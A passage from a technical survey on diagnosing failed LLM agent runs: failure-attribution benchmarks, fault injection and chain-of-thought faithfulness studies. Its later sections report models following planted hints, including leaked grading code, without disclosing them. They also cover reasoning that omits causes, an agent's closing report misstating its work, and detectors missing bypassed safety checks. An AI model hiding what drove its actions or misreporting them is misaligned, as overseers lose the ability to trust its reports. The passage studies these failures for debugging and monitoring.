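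The ALFWorld runs illustrate why the timing of a warning also matters. Among runs with at least one wrong step, the first wrong step came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama. Both models' stated confidence in that step averaged about 0.85. In roughly six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake. Only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps the agents used to recover. A warning late in such a run could be accurate but come too late to help. Benchmarks of failed runs test whether anyone can find the faulty step afterwards, but an intervention has to come before the consequences of that step use up the step budget.

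Estimating the advantage of intervening is harder than estimating the risk. A log of past runs records what happened when the agent continued, but usually not what would have happened if someone had stepped in at the same point. Lin and colleagues found no standard way to estimate or benchmark this advantage, and they argue that if a score triggers interventions, tests of it should measure the outcomes that follow. In a simulator, a developer can copy a run at step D, ask a clerk in one copy and let the other continue. With real payments, the company sees only one of the two, and the outcome also depends on how the clerk handles the question.

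## Benchmarks of failed runs: finding the step that went wrong

After a payment goes wrong, the developer has a finished trace and needs to know what to repair. Researchers call this problem failure attribution, which means using the record of a failed run to identify the agent responsible and the step where it went wrong. Most of the research concerns systems in which several agents share the work, such as one that plans and another that browses the web. Agent-level accuracy is the share of runs in which a method identifies the agent labelled in the benchmark, and step-level accuracy is the share in which it identifies the exact step labelled.

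### What makes a step decisive

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, give a formal definition of the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that would have followed if the agent had taken a correct action at step t, with everything before t unchanged. The decisive step is then

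t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }.

The log records only τ, so anyone who names a decisive step from it is predicting how a different run would have gone.

A hypothetical run with two errors shows how much depends on that prediction. In this run, the company from the invoice example now divides the work among three agents, and a supplier sends an invoice for €1,280.

| Step | Agent | Action |
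|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reader | Copies the invoice total as €1,820 |
| 2 | Checker | Looks up the purchase order, which gives €1,280 |
| 3 | Checker | Reports that the invoice matches the order |
| 4 | Payer | Pays €1,820 |

If the reader had copied the total correctly, the payer would have sent €1,280. If the checker had reported the mismatch, the reader could have looked at the invoice again, and the company would probably also have paid the right amount. Both steps are candidates, and the formula selects step 1 because it is earlier. But if the scan were so smudged that the reader got the total wrong every time, correcting step 3 would only lead to another misreading, and step 3 would no longer be a candidate. A reviewer can't tell from the four rows whether the scan was that smudged.

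Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define the decisive step differently, as the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails. The run could still succeed after step 1, because comparing the totals is the checker's job, so this definition places the fault with the checker at step 3. Each definition suggests a reasonable repair, better reading for the first and better checking for the second. But a method that identifies the right agent and step under one definition would get both wrong under the other.

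Some failures have no decisive step as the formula defines it. If the payer had also used an out-of-date account number, correcting only the total or only the account would still have left the payment wrong. Because of sampling, the same correction might also lead to success in only seven of ten reruns. A fuller definition would compare the probability of success with and without correcting step t, and estimating those probabilities requires repeated reruns.

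### From output logs to full traces

The Who&When benchmark introduced this task in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs: 126 from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, and 58 from Magentic-One, which has a fixed team under one coordinating agent. In the original tests, the language model GPT-4o received each full log at once. Chen and colleagues report that it scored 51.1% to 54.3% for identifying the agent at fault and 12.5% to 13.5% for identifying the step. TRAIL, also from 2025, covers the broader task of locating problems in structured traces.

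Those scores are now out of date, and the step-level ones were weaker than they look. Zhu and colleagues repeated the test and compared GPT-4o with random guessing. Guessing found the right step more often, by 15.1% to 11.9% on the Captain-Agent runs and 4.6% to 2.9% on the longer Magentic-One runs. GPT-4o did better, at 20.1% and 6.9%, when it was given the correct answer to the task and examined the steps one by one.

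Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. For the overpaid invoice, such a log would show that the payer sent €1,820, but not whether it had received the purchase order. Chen and colleagues examined the 184 runs and concluded that in at least 21% of them, developers could not reliably find the fault from outputs alone.

TraceElephant is a new benchmark for measuring how much the missing material helps in finding the step that went wrong. Software placed between the agents and the model recorded every request and response in 380 runs on research questions, web tasks and programming problems. The benchmark consists of the 220 runs that failed, of which 85 came from Captain-Agent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single coding agent, but its planning and tool-use modules count as separate agents here.

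In the main test, GPT-4o had the correct answer to the task or, for a programming problem, the test results. It could open the input and output of any step before identifying the one that went wrong. Chen and colleagues then withheld parts of the trace.

| What GPT-4o could read | Agent-level accuracy | Step-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system and its settings | 57% | 23% |
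| No step inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Step outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper's headline gain of 76% is relative. Step-level accuracy rises from 17% to 30%, or 13 percentage points. That is still a large effect for a change in record-keeping, and the inputs account for more of it than the system description does. OpenTelemetry's default trace omits both inputs and outputs, so a company that relies on it has less information than GPT-4o had in the bottom row.

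Even with the full trace, GPT-4o named the wrong step in seven runs out of ten. Unreliable labels may account for some of these errors. Three people with at least a year's experience of debugging such systems wrote the labels, and their first independent answers had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and about 0 means agreement no better than chance. If a disagreement simply means naming a different step, 0.64 implies that two annotators differed in roughly a third of runs. According to the paper, the three divided the runs evenly among themselves, so it is also unclear how many runs had more than one independent reader.

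The annotators then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed. Every run therefore has a single label, but their agreement does not show that correcting the chosen step would have made the run succeed. When experienced people differ this often, an answer one step away from the label may be defensible, but exact-match scoring counts it as wrong.

Accuracy also depended on when the error occurred. Chen and colleagues divided the labelled steps for Magentic-One into thirds, and accuracy was 8% for early steps, 19% for middle steps and 52% for late ones. They suggest that a bad plan may have no visible effect until much later, while a late error often produces an obvious contradiction or a crash nearby. The benchmark's runs from Magentic-One and SWE-Agent mostly went wrong early, so developers of similar systems should expect the most help with late errors, which are less common.

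### Small models trained to find the fault

StepFinder does not ask a language model to reason about the log. A small embedding model turns the text of each step, and the name of the agent that took it, into lists of numbers. A neural network then reads the sequence forwards and backwards, compares every pair of steps, and gives each step a score:

score(t) = ℓ(t) + β × Δ(t) − γ × (t − 1) / (T − 1).

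Here ℓ(t) is the network's estimate that step t is at fault, Δ(t) measures how abruptly the numbers change around step t, and T is the length of the run. The last term lowers the scores of later steps, because early errors tend to cause later ones. The method selects the step with the highest score as the one at fault.

On Who&When, StepFinder found the right step in 29.6% of the Captain-Agent runs and 23.0% of the Magentic-One runs. It does not name the agent responsible. When it could offer three candidate steps, they included the right one in 60.3% of the Captain-Agent runs and 30.5% of the Magentic-One runs, which could greatly reduce how much of a short Captain-Agent trace a developer has to read. StepFinder took 0.61 seconds per Captain-Agent trace, compared with 2.92 seconds for GPT-4o reading the whole log at once.

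Some of this accuracy comes from penalizing later steps, because errors in these benchmarks usually occur early. Without the penalty, the two scores dropped to 27.0% and 20.1%. The penalty could mislead in a system that tends to fail at the end, for example when it writes to a database. Zhu and colleagues also used grid search to choose separate settings for the two groups of runs, so the scores are optimistic if that search used the test runs.

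To make the 4,168 training examples, the researchers started from real failed runs and had a language model write new failures for the same tasks and label the faulty step in each. No agent carried out the rewritten runs, so the only evidence that the labelled step was decisive is what the model wrote. The Who&When test runs are real and come from different tasks, so the test scores deserve more trust than the training labels.

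*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) assesses agents and steps together. Its model links each step to the ones before and after it, and learns separately from each direction. Earlier steps help determine whether an action was reasonable, while later ones show its effects. The model also summarizes each agent's steps and uses that summary when assessing each step, because an action that is normal for an agent that makes payments may be suspicious for one that does checks.

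The team tested ASCon on TracerTraj, which has one root fault per run. After training on 3,208 runs, ASCon named the right agent in 81.0% of 790 test runs and the right step in 63.3%. StepFinder, trained on the same data, reached 75.2% for agents and 52.7% for steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large general-purpose model without special training, reached 54.3% and 32.7%.

Many real failures involve more than one fault, so the team tested ASCon on Aegis-Bench, where a run may have several faulty agents. ASCon gives each agent its own probability of being at fault, which lets it name several. The score is F1, which balances the share of named agents that are actually faulty (precision, P) against the share of faulty agents found (recall, R): F1 = 2PR / (P + R). ASCon scored 86.5% for naming the faulty agents, almost the same as the best existing method's 86.6%. For matching each faulty agent to the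 correct one of 14 failure types, ASCon scored 31.8% and the existing method 17.9%. Both methods can therefore usually identify the faulty agents, but neither reliably identifies the type of failure. The Aegis-Bench tests did not score individual steps.

### Why the 2026 scores do not form a league table

| Test runs | Method | Agent-level | Step-level | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceElephant, 220 | GPT-4o with the full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% | Chen and colleagues |
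| Who&When, 126 and 58 | StepFinder | not tested | 29.6% and 23.0% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Who&When, 184 | StepFinder, trained on TracerTraj | 42.9% | 19.0% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Who&When, 184 | ASCon, trained on TracerTraj | 45.7% | 20.1% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Who&When, 184 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ASCon's scores | 67.4% | 43.5% | Jiang and colleagues |
| TracerTraj, 790 | ASCon | 81.0% | 63.3% | Jiang and colleagues |

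StepFinder's two scores in the second row average about 27.5% over all 184 runs. The ASCon paper trained StepFinder on different data, and it scored 19.0% on the same runs. StepFinder and ASCon differ by only about one point in the third and fourth rows, so the training set made a bigger difference than the choice between the two methods.

ASCon's fall from 63.3% on TracerTraj to 20.1% on Who&When is the most important result here for a developer. The model may have learned patterns specific to particular agent systems, or TracerTraj's faults may be easier to recognize because its creators made many of them by deliberately altering steps. Jiang and colleagues do not separate these explanations. A company without labelled runs of its own should not expect the higher figure on its agents.

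Combining DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ASCon gave a more promising result, shown in the fifth row. DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone found the right step in 22.3% of Who&When runs, and ASCon alone in 20.1%. Together they found it in 43.5%, slightly more than the sum. So in some runs, the language model must have picked the right step from further down ASCon's list when neither model would have ranked it first alone. Using a small model to narrow the search and a large one to read the candidates may work better than using either alone, though the evidence comes from one benchmark.

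Zhu and colleagues list higher scores for two other methods on the Captain-Agent runs, 37.3% for AgenTracer and 36.2% for CDC-MAS, but they copied these from the original papers without rerunning the methods. The newest general-purpose models in these comparisons are DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the scores do not show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

### Breaking a run on purpose

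Researchers can avoid disputes over labels by introducing the fault themselves. AgenTracer and Aegis, the projects behind TracerTraj and Aegis-Bench, do this by altering selected steps of agent runs. If a run succeeded before the change and fails after it, the altered step is decisive almost by construction, although the second run might have failed anyway.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, ask whether a language model can identify faults in an agent's surroundings, such as a slow tool or a misdirected request. They ran each of five applications on the same five inputs, once under each of ten kinds of fault and once with no fault, and recorded 275 traces. They injected the faults with code at the boundary of each tool, model or agent. They then removed every mark of the injection from the trace and checked that the fault's effect was still visible when compared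 with the fault-free run. All agents used the same small model with random sampling turned off.

The best detector, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ranked the right fault type first in 24.8% of faulty runs, compared with about 9% for guessing. It named the right component in 31% of the runs that had one to name, and both the type and the component in 22%. Its success varied greatly with the type of fault. In the next table, a faulty run counts as a success if the right type was among the detector's first three guesses.

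| Injected fault | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | 25 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Request to another agent times out | 20 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Tool responds 15 seconds late | 9 of 25 | 11 of 25 |
| Task goes to the wrong agent | 3 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Tool output altered | 5 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| Safety check bypassed | 1 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| No fault (recognized as normal) | 24 of 25 | 22 of 25 |

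The detectors were good at finding faults that a conventional dashboard would already flag. They almost always missed a bypassed safety check, because the trace contains an ordinary "pass" verdict, just as the payment to the wrong account had the status OK. To recognize that fault, a reviewer needs the company's rules as well as the trace.

Adding the fault-free run of the same input for comparison helped identify faults that change a measurable value, such as response size or speed. Qwen3-14B's success rate rose by 55 percentage points for oversized responses and by 35 points for slow tools. It did not improve for bypassed safety checks, because a genuine check also returns "pass" on a harmless request. Developers can often produce a fault-free run in testing but rarely have one for a customer's request in production.

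These labels also record only the fault that the researchers injected, which may not have caused a failure. An agent may retry a slow tool and still finish its task, or it may fail because of a different step.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that developers can use to run such experiments on their own systems. It records OpenTelemetry traces and can delay, drop or shorten messages between agents, or make tool and model calls fail. A faulty operation appears as the same type of span as a normal one, with extra fields that identify the fault, so a developer can compare traces with and without the fault.

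The team tested the tool by adding a one-second delay to a model call in 30 programming tasks, running each task five times per condition. In a simple two-agent system, the delay lengthened the run by an average of 1.05 seconds. In ChatDev, a larger system that imitates a software company, it lengthened the run by an average of 48.1 seconds, with a median of 13.9. Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret this as a small disturbance cascading through later steps. But ChatDev's runs can vary in length without any fault, and the reported means and medians don't show how much of the 48 seconds is ordinary variation. The test measures only slowdown. The tool does not yet rank possible causes, so developers still have to compare the traces themselves.

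### Rerunning from an edited step

For a natural failure, the closest thing to a test of the counterfactual is to go back to the suspected step, correct it and let the agent continue. *DoVer* (2026) builds debugging around interventions of this kind, and Chen and colleagues include a version in their TraceElephant experiments. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads the full trace and proposes up to three candidate steps, each with a reason and a description of what the step should have produced.
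2. The software replays the run up to a candidate step.
3. It changes the model's input at that step to steer the agent away from the supposed mistake.
4. It watches the next three steps to see whether the agent behaves as predicted and whether the old error returns.

This raised step-level accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more correct answers in 220 runs. The modest gain makes sense because a rerun can only choose among the candidates GPT-4o proposed, which may not include the right step.

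The procedure also falls well short of the definition. Chen and colleagues did not let the edited runs finish, because many tasks fail for deeper reasons and a corrected run may still fail later. Three better steps therefore show that the edit had a local effect, but not that the run would have succeeded. GPT-4o also wrote the description of correct behaviour itself, so a mistaken explanation of the failure could pass a test based on that same explanation.

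A stronger test would finish each run and include a control group. Suppose a developer edits step 3 and gets eight successes in ten reruns, but ten reruns without the edit produce five. With samples this small, a gap of that size would arise by chance about a third of the time. The developer also has to restore the agent's environment as well as the conversation. A test database can be reset, but a website may have changed since the original run.

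Causal graphs are meant to identify the step that went wrong without reruns. GraphTracer draws a graph of how information passes between agents and traces an error backwards through it, while CDC-MAS infers which steps depended on which. To support a causal claim, the graph's edges must represent information the model used, whereas the data-flow edges in the invoice graph represent only information it had available. The graph must also include every important influence, and the remaining edges must still hold after someone corrects a step.

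Jiang and colleagues tested inferred dependencies in their model, which normally uses only the order of the steps. When they replaced the links based on order with dependencies inferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, step-level accuracy fell by about 6 points on both the coding and the mathematics runs, although agent-level accuracy on coding rose by 3 points. This tests whether the inferred dependencies help one model's predictions, not whether they are correct. Still, it suggests that an inferred dependency graph should be tested against a plain list of steps before being preferred to one.

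### When most runs do not fail

Who&When and TraceElephant contain only failed runs, so the methods tested on them don't have to detect whether a run failed. A company first has to find out which of its runs failed, and most may be fine. Step-level accuracy on TraceElephant also fell from 30.3% to 26.1% when the correct answer to the task was not provided. These tasks have correct answers because they come from public benchmarks. For an open-ended request, such as drafting a reply to a complaint, people may not agree on whether the agent failed.

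A method that looks useful on a set of failed runs could still give developers too many false alarms when most runs are normal. In the fault-injection study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly reported a fault in three of 25 normal runs, or 12%. With so few runs this is a rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. At 12%, a detector checking 1,000 production runs, 10 of them faulty, would flag about 119 of the 990 normal runs. Even if it also caught all 10 faults, only about one alarm in 13 would be real.

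Studying only failures also hides how often successful runs contain the same mistakes. If half of all failed runs include a malformed tool call, for example, that mistake is less likely to explain the failures if half of the successful runs include one too. TraceElephant collected 160 successful runs that could provide this comparison but left them out of the benchmark.

### Feature attribution and trace rubrics

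Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, compare failed runs with successful ones as part of a broader argument about explanation methods. Feature attribution, the standard approach for simple models, assigns each part of the input a share of the credit for the output. SHAP, a widely used version, calculates a feature's share from how much the prediction changes when that feature is added to different combinations of the others. The researchers first tested attribution on the task of sorting job advertisements into IT and non-IT. When they slightly altered the data, the ranking of important words changed little for a simple model (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means an identical order) and more for a neural network (0.61).

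GPT-5 read the trace of each agent run and flagged which of six written criteria, called rubrics, the agent had violated. The criteria included whether the agent chose suitable tools and whether it kept a consistent picture of the situation. The runs came from TAU-bench Airline, where an agent handles requests to change or cancel flights, and AssistantBench, where it searches the web.

On the airline tasks, GPT-5 flagged inconsistent state tracking in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. An agent with this fault might change a booking and then keep acting on the old flight. Of the flagged runs, 37.5% succeeded, compared with 73.5% of the others.

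The association is plausible, but it is based on 50 runs. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, which gives a 95% interval for the ratio of roughly 1.2 to 6.3. A standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.014, which is not significant after the usual correction for testing six criteria. Another table in the paper instead counts 22 failures and 28 successes. The ratio could be as low as 2.1 or as high as 5.5, depending on which three runs changed category.

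What the flags measure is less clear. GPT-5 did not see whether each run had succeeded, but a trace can reveal the outcome. If the last messages show a confused agent and an unhappy customer, a judge may find more fault with the earlier steps. Long runs also offer more chances for an inconsistency, and difficult tasks may cause both inconsistencies and failures. The study reports no comparison of GPT-5's flags with human judgements, and no rerun in which someone corrected the agent's understanding of the situation. It therefore supports checking state tracking first, but does not establish that these errors caused the failures.

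Other criteria show why it helps to compare failed runs with successful ones. GPT-5 flagged incorrect tool use in 45.2% of successful airline runs but only 31.6% of failed ones. A developer who read only the failed runs might have worked on fixing tool calls that agents usually recover from.

The AssistantBench results can't support a similar comparison, because only 2 of the 33 runs succeeded. GPT-5 flagged poor tool choice in 48.4% of failures and in neither success, and the paper calls this a decisive kind of error. But even if successful runs were flagged at the same rate as failures, there would be about a 27% chance that neither of the two was flagged.

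Chaduvula and colleagues did not test feature attribution and trace rubrics on equal terms, though they conclude that the rubrics can diagnose a particular agent run and feature attribution cannot. They reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no flags from GPT-5, trained a simple model to predict success from those flags, and applied SHAP to that model. SHAP ranked goal alignment, state tracking and correct tool use as most influential, but it could not have identified a step because its input contained no steps. The study also has no labelled decisive steps, so there is no way to measure how often the rubrics identify the right one. Chen and colleagues' results suggest caution, as GPT-4o missed the labelled step in most runs even with full traces and the correct answers.

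## Experiments on reasoning text and self-reports: do they state what drove the action?

Before the invoice agent paid the wrong account, it wrote "These match, so proceed to payment." Afterwards it reported that the invoice matched its purchase order. A developer who has found the faulty step will look to these sentences for the reason, but such text can mislead in several ways. The reasoning text omits a cause if the supplier's sentence about new bank details led to the payment and the text never mentions it. The closing message is inaccurate because the trace contains two different account numbers. The agent could also have abandoned a stated plan, for example by writing "I'll check the account number" and then not checking it.

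A reviewer can find an inaccurate report or an abandoned plan by reading the trace, since both concern what the agent did, but finding an omitted cause takes an experiment. An abandoned plan may not be a mistake, because an agent that learns something new should often change its plan.

### Planting a hint

In the most common experiment, researchers add a known influence to the agent's input and check whether the reasoning text mentions it. Suppose a developer collects 200 invoices that the agent refers to a clerk instead of paying. She adds "The finance director thinks this one is fine" to each and runs the agent again, and it pays 60 of them. In 45 of those 60 runs, the reasoning text gives the director's opinion as a reason to pay, so the faithfulness rate is 75%.

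That percentage measures how often the text mentions one planted influence, in the runs where the influence seems to have changed the decision. Some of the 60 decisions may have changed by chance. If the agent pays 12 of the 200 invoices when the developer reruns it without the extra sentence, then about 12 of the 60 payments probably had nothing to do with the director. Excluding them, the rate could be from 69% to 94%, depending on how many of those 12 runs have text that mentions the director.

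The 140 runs in which the agent still asked a clerk don't count, although such runs are usually the majority. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67–76% of cases, and many of them failed to mention the cue.

*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports a 2026 replication on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 series. A researcher designed the project, and Redwood Research's automated research software carried it out. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA and from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, with one of six hints. In one hint, the user suggested an answer, and another showed what looked like leaked grading code.

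All thirty models in the replication followed some incorrect hints. Newer Claude models followed hints less often than older ones, but much more often than the "essentially not at all" that Anthropic reported in one of its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. These results are evidence against Anthropic's claim, made in several system cards, that its recent models no longer used such hints enough for the test to work.

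The reasoning text was also more likely to disclose a hint when the hint was wrong, by a median of about 34 percentage points. Part of that gap is to be expected, because a model that follows a correct hint may also have solved the problem itself. When the researcher excluded every question the model got right at least once in repeated attempts without a hint, the gap shrank to 19 points but persisted for all thirty models. The figures for correct hints are based on few questions, often only a few dozen per model.

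Comparisons between old and new models are harder to interpret. GPT-5 fairly often disclosed the hints it followed, while the GPT-5.6 models rarely did. But for all the GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models, the judge could read only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit the full text's passing references to a hint.

### How much the judge matters

Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether a piece of reasoning discloses a hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) shows how much the choice of judge can affect the result. Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six types of hint. Five of these types added text to the question, and they changed the model's answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases.

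Young classified each case using two methods. The first used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second searched for telltale words such as "professor", counted any match as disclosure, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint pointing to a wrong answer | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to word search and panel |
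|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The difference is largest for the professor hint. Reasoning such as "The professor thinks C. Let me work it out… so C" mentions the hint but presents the answer as independent work. A word search counts this as disclosure, but a judge looking for dependence on the hint may not. The choice of method also changes which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models according to Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%, and first according to the other method, with 98.9%. Companies comparing models by published faithfulness rates should therefore check that the same judge scored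 all of them.

This problem also affects comparisons with earlier studies. Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023, when they showed that biasing features in a prompt could change a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) extended it to models trained to reason at length. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%. He suggests that the difference comes from his more explicit hints, a different version of the model and a broader definition of disclosure. The thirty-model replication also found a much higher rate for DeepSeek-R1 than Anthropic did, but the rate was close to Anthropic's when an older model, Claude 3 Opus, judged the same text.

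*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes this measure, arguing that a missing mention does not prove the reasoning unfaithful, because that inference assumes a model's computation can be neatly written out as a series of steps. The objection is partly fair, since a person who pays an invoice also can't list everything that affected the decision. But if the text leaves out the director's opinion, a reviewer still can't tell from it whether that opinion changed the decision.

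Close reading may not reveal the omission either. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The reasoning for the opposite answers was 96% as similar as reasoning that led to the same answer, and only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed with its answer. Text similarity is a crude measure, since arguments for and against a payment can share most of their words. Even so, a reader who sees only one version would have little reason to suspect that the model could have argued the other way.

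The text that influences an agent is often in a document or tool result rather than in the user's instruction. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) compares identical cues in a user's message and in a tool's output. Its title indicates that faithfulness depends on where the cue appears, so a faithfulness rate measured with hints in the user's question may not hold for a sentence in an invoice.

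### Reasoning that mentions a hint, and answers that don't

Most users read the final answer and never see the reasoning. Young searched the reasoning and the answer for words related to the hint. On average across the 12 models, the reasoning contained such words in about 87.5% of the cases where the hint influenced the model, and the answer did in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

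*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) counts where the hint was mentioned in 10,506 answers that it had influenced. Only the reasoning mentioned it in 55.4% of cases, only the answer did in 0.5%, and neither did in 11.8%. These counts show that a word appeared, not that the text presented the hint as a reason. They also don't show an intention to hide anything, because answers are usually shorter than the reasoning and leave out most of the working. But if the agent mentions the director's opinion in its reasoning and not in its closing message, the accounts clerk has no chance to object that the director never saw the invoice, whether or not the omission was deliberate.

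### Changing the reasoning and watching the action

A developer can also edit the reasoning text to test whether the action depends on it. Suppose a developer saves 50 runs of the invoice agent just before the payment decision, and in each the account number differs from the one on file. With its own reasoning, the agent pays in 5 of them. The developer then copies each run, changes the copy so that the account numbers match, lets the agent write its reasoning there, and pastes that reasoning into the original run. The agent now pays in 40. The difference of 35 runs out of 50, or 70 percentage points, measures how strongly the payment depends on the reasoning text.

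This measures something different from the hint test's percentage. If the director's opinion led the agent to write "the account looks fine", that sentence could cause the payment without mentioning the director's opinion. An agent could therefore follow its reasoning every time and never disclose a hint. Even if deleting the reasoning doesn't change the action, the text may accurately describe a decision that the model can reach without writing anything down.

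Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, ran this kind of experiment on a small file-system agent. The agent had to move unlocked log files to an archive and never touch a locked file. Occasionally, a background job locked or unlocked a file and announced which file had changed, but not whether it was now locked. The agent could always work this out from the history in its prompt. The experiment used two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can both run with reasoning on or off.

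Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. With reasoning, the rate fell to between 1.4% and 2.3%, depending on how much earlier text stayed in the prompt. Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. To find out what caused the improvement, the researchers took 400 saved prompts for each model and supplied different text before the next command.

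| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B: attempts on locked files | Qwen3.5-9B: attempts on locked files |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Dots, as long as the model's own reasoning | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning the model wrote for another run | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Accurate table of every file's state | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

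The dots gave the model as many extra tokens as its own reasoning, but they didn't help. Having the facts wasn't enough either, since the models often moved a file that the table listed as locked. The benefit came from text that worked through this history and ended in a decision about what to do.

The researchers then swapped reasoning between pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs when it had its own reasoning, but it moved the file in 43 when given reasoning written for the unlocked version. When they held the reasoning constant, changing the history altered the outcome in at most two pairs. Editing only the statements about the lock changed the outcome in one pair, so the action seems to depend more on the plan in the reasoning than on any particular fact stated there.

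For Qwen3-8B, this held even when the lock had changed since the start. For Qwen3.5-9B, a swap made little difference in that harder case. Both are small models from one developer, tested in a toy environment. Still, the experiment establishes that reasoning text can be a cause of what an agent does and is not always a justification for a decision already made.

Earlier reasoning can also mislead someone who reads the log if the facts have since changed. In one test, a note correctly recorded that a file was unlocked, but the file was later locked. With such notes in its prompt and reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 without the notes. A reviewer who finds "the account is verified" at step three of a trace should check whether anything changed before the payment at step nine.

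*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) gives an example in which researchers inserted into DeepSeek-R1's reasoning a decision to leave Abraham Lincoln off a list. The model continued in the first person as if the decision were its own, and its answer to the user did not disclose the inserted reason. The explanation a user reads can therefore omit a cause that appears in the reasoning.

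### From reasons to decision, and from decision to action

An agent may also give reasoning that doesn't support its decision. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) separates that problem from a mismatch between decision and action. In the study, agents played poker in a simulator. At each turn, they estimated their chance of winning and the minimum chance that would justify a bet, stated a rule for combining the two, and announced a decision.

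The agents almost always did what they had announced. When Claude Haiku 4.5 marked its decision with an explicit label, the mismatch rate between decision and action was 0.7%. When software instead guessed the decision from phrases in the free text, the apparent rate was 26.4%. Reasoning such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger" contains two possible decisions, and simple software often picks the wrong one. Anyone who reports that an agent ignores its own reasoning should first rule out this error.

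Many decisions did not follow from the stated rule. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its chance of winning at 0.42, against a required 0.167. Its rule was to raise if the estimate exceeded the requirement by more than 0.05, so it should have raised. It called instead, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Such errors made up a third of the mistakes that Wang could classify, and 217 of the 218 were too cautious. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut them from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. For another model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, they made up only 8% of the classifiable mistakes.

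A reviewer can find this type of error without an experiment if the agent states its inputs, rule and decision separately. The invoice agent could record both account numbers, the rule that they must match, and its decision. Software could then block a payment that breaks that rule. This check wouldn't reveal what caused the error, but the clerk would no longer need to know the cause.

### The case for reasoning text as evidence

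Hint tests mostly use influences that a model can process without writing out any reasoning, such as "The correct answer is A." Harder tasks may require the model to write out more of the relevant reasoning, and the text may then be enough for a monitor to work even if it is incomplete.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in August 2025 in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. The researchers chose mathematics problems with whole-number answers that a model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from a clue. They wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, the model had to count the characters in a line of text and add 4,002. For each clue, they estimated the probability that the model would give the clue's answer immediately, without reasoning. They classified a clue as requiring reasoning if that probability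 was 1% or less.

METR also used a looser definition of faithfulness, which requires only that the reasoning include every important step. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This reasoning meets the looser definition but fails the strict test because it gives a false source for the calculation.

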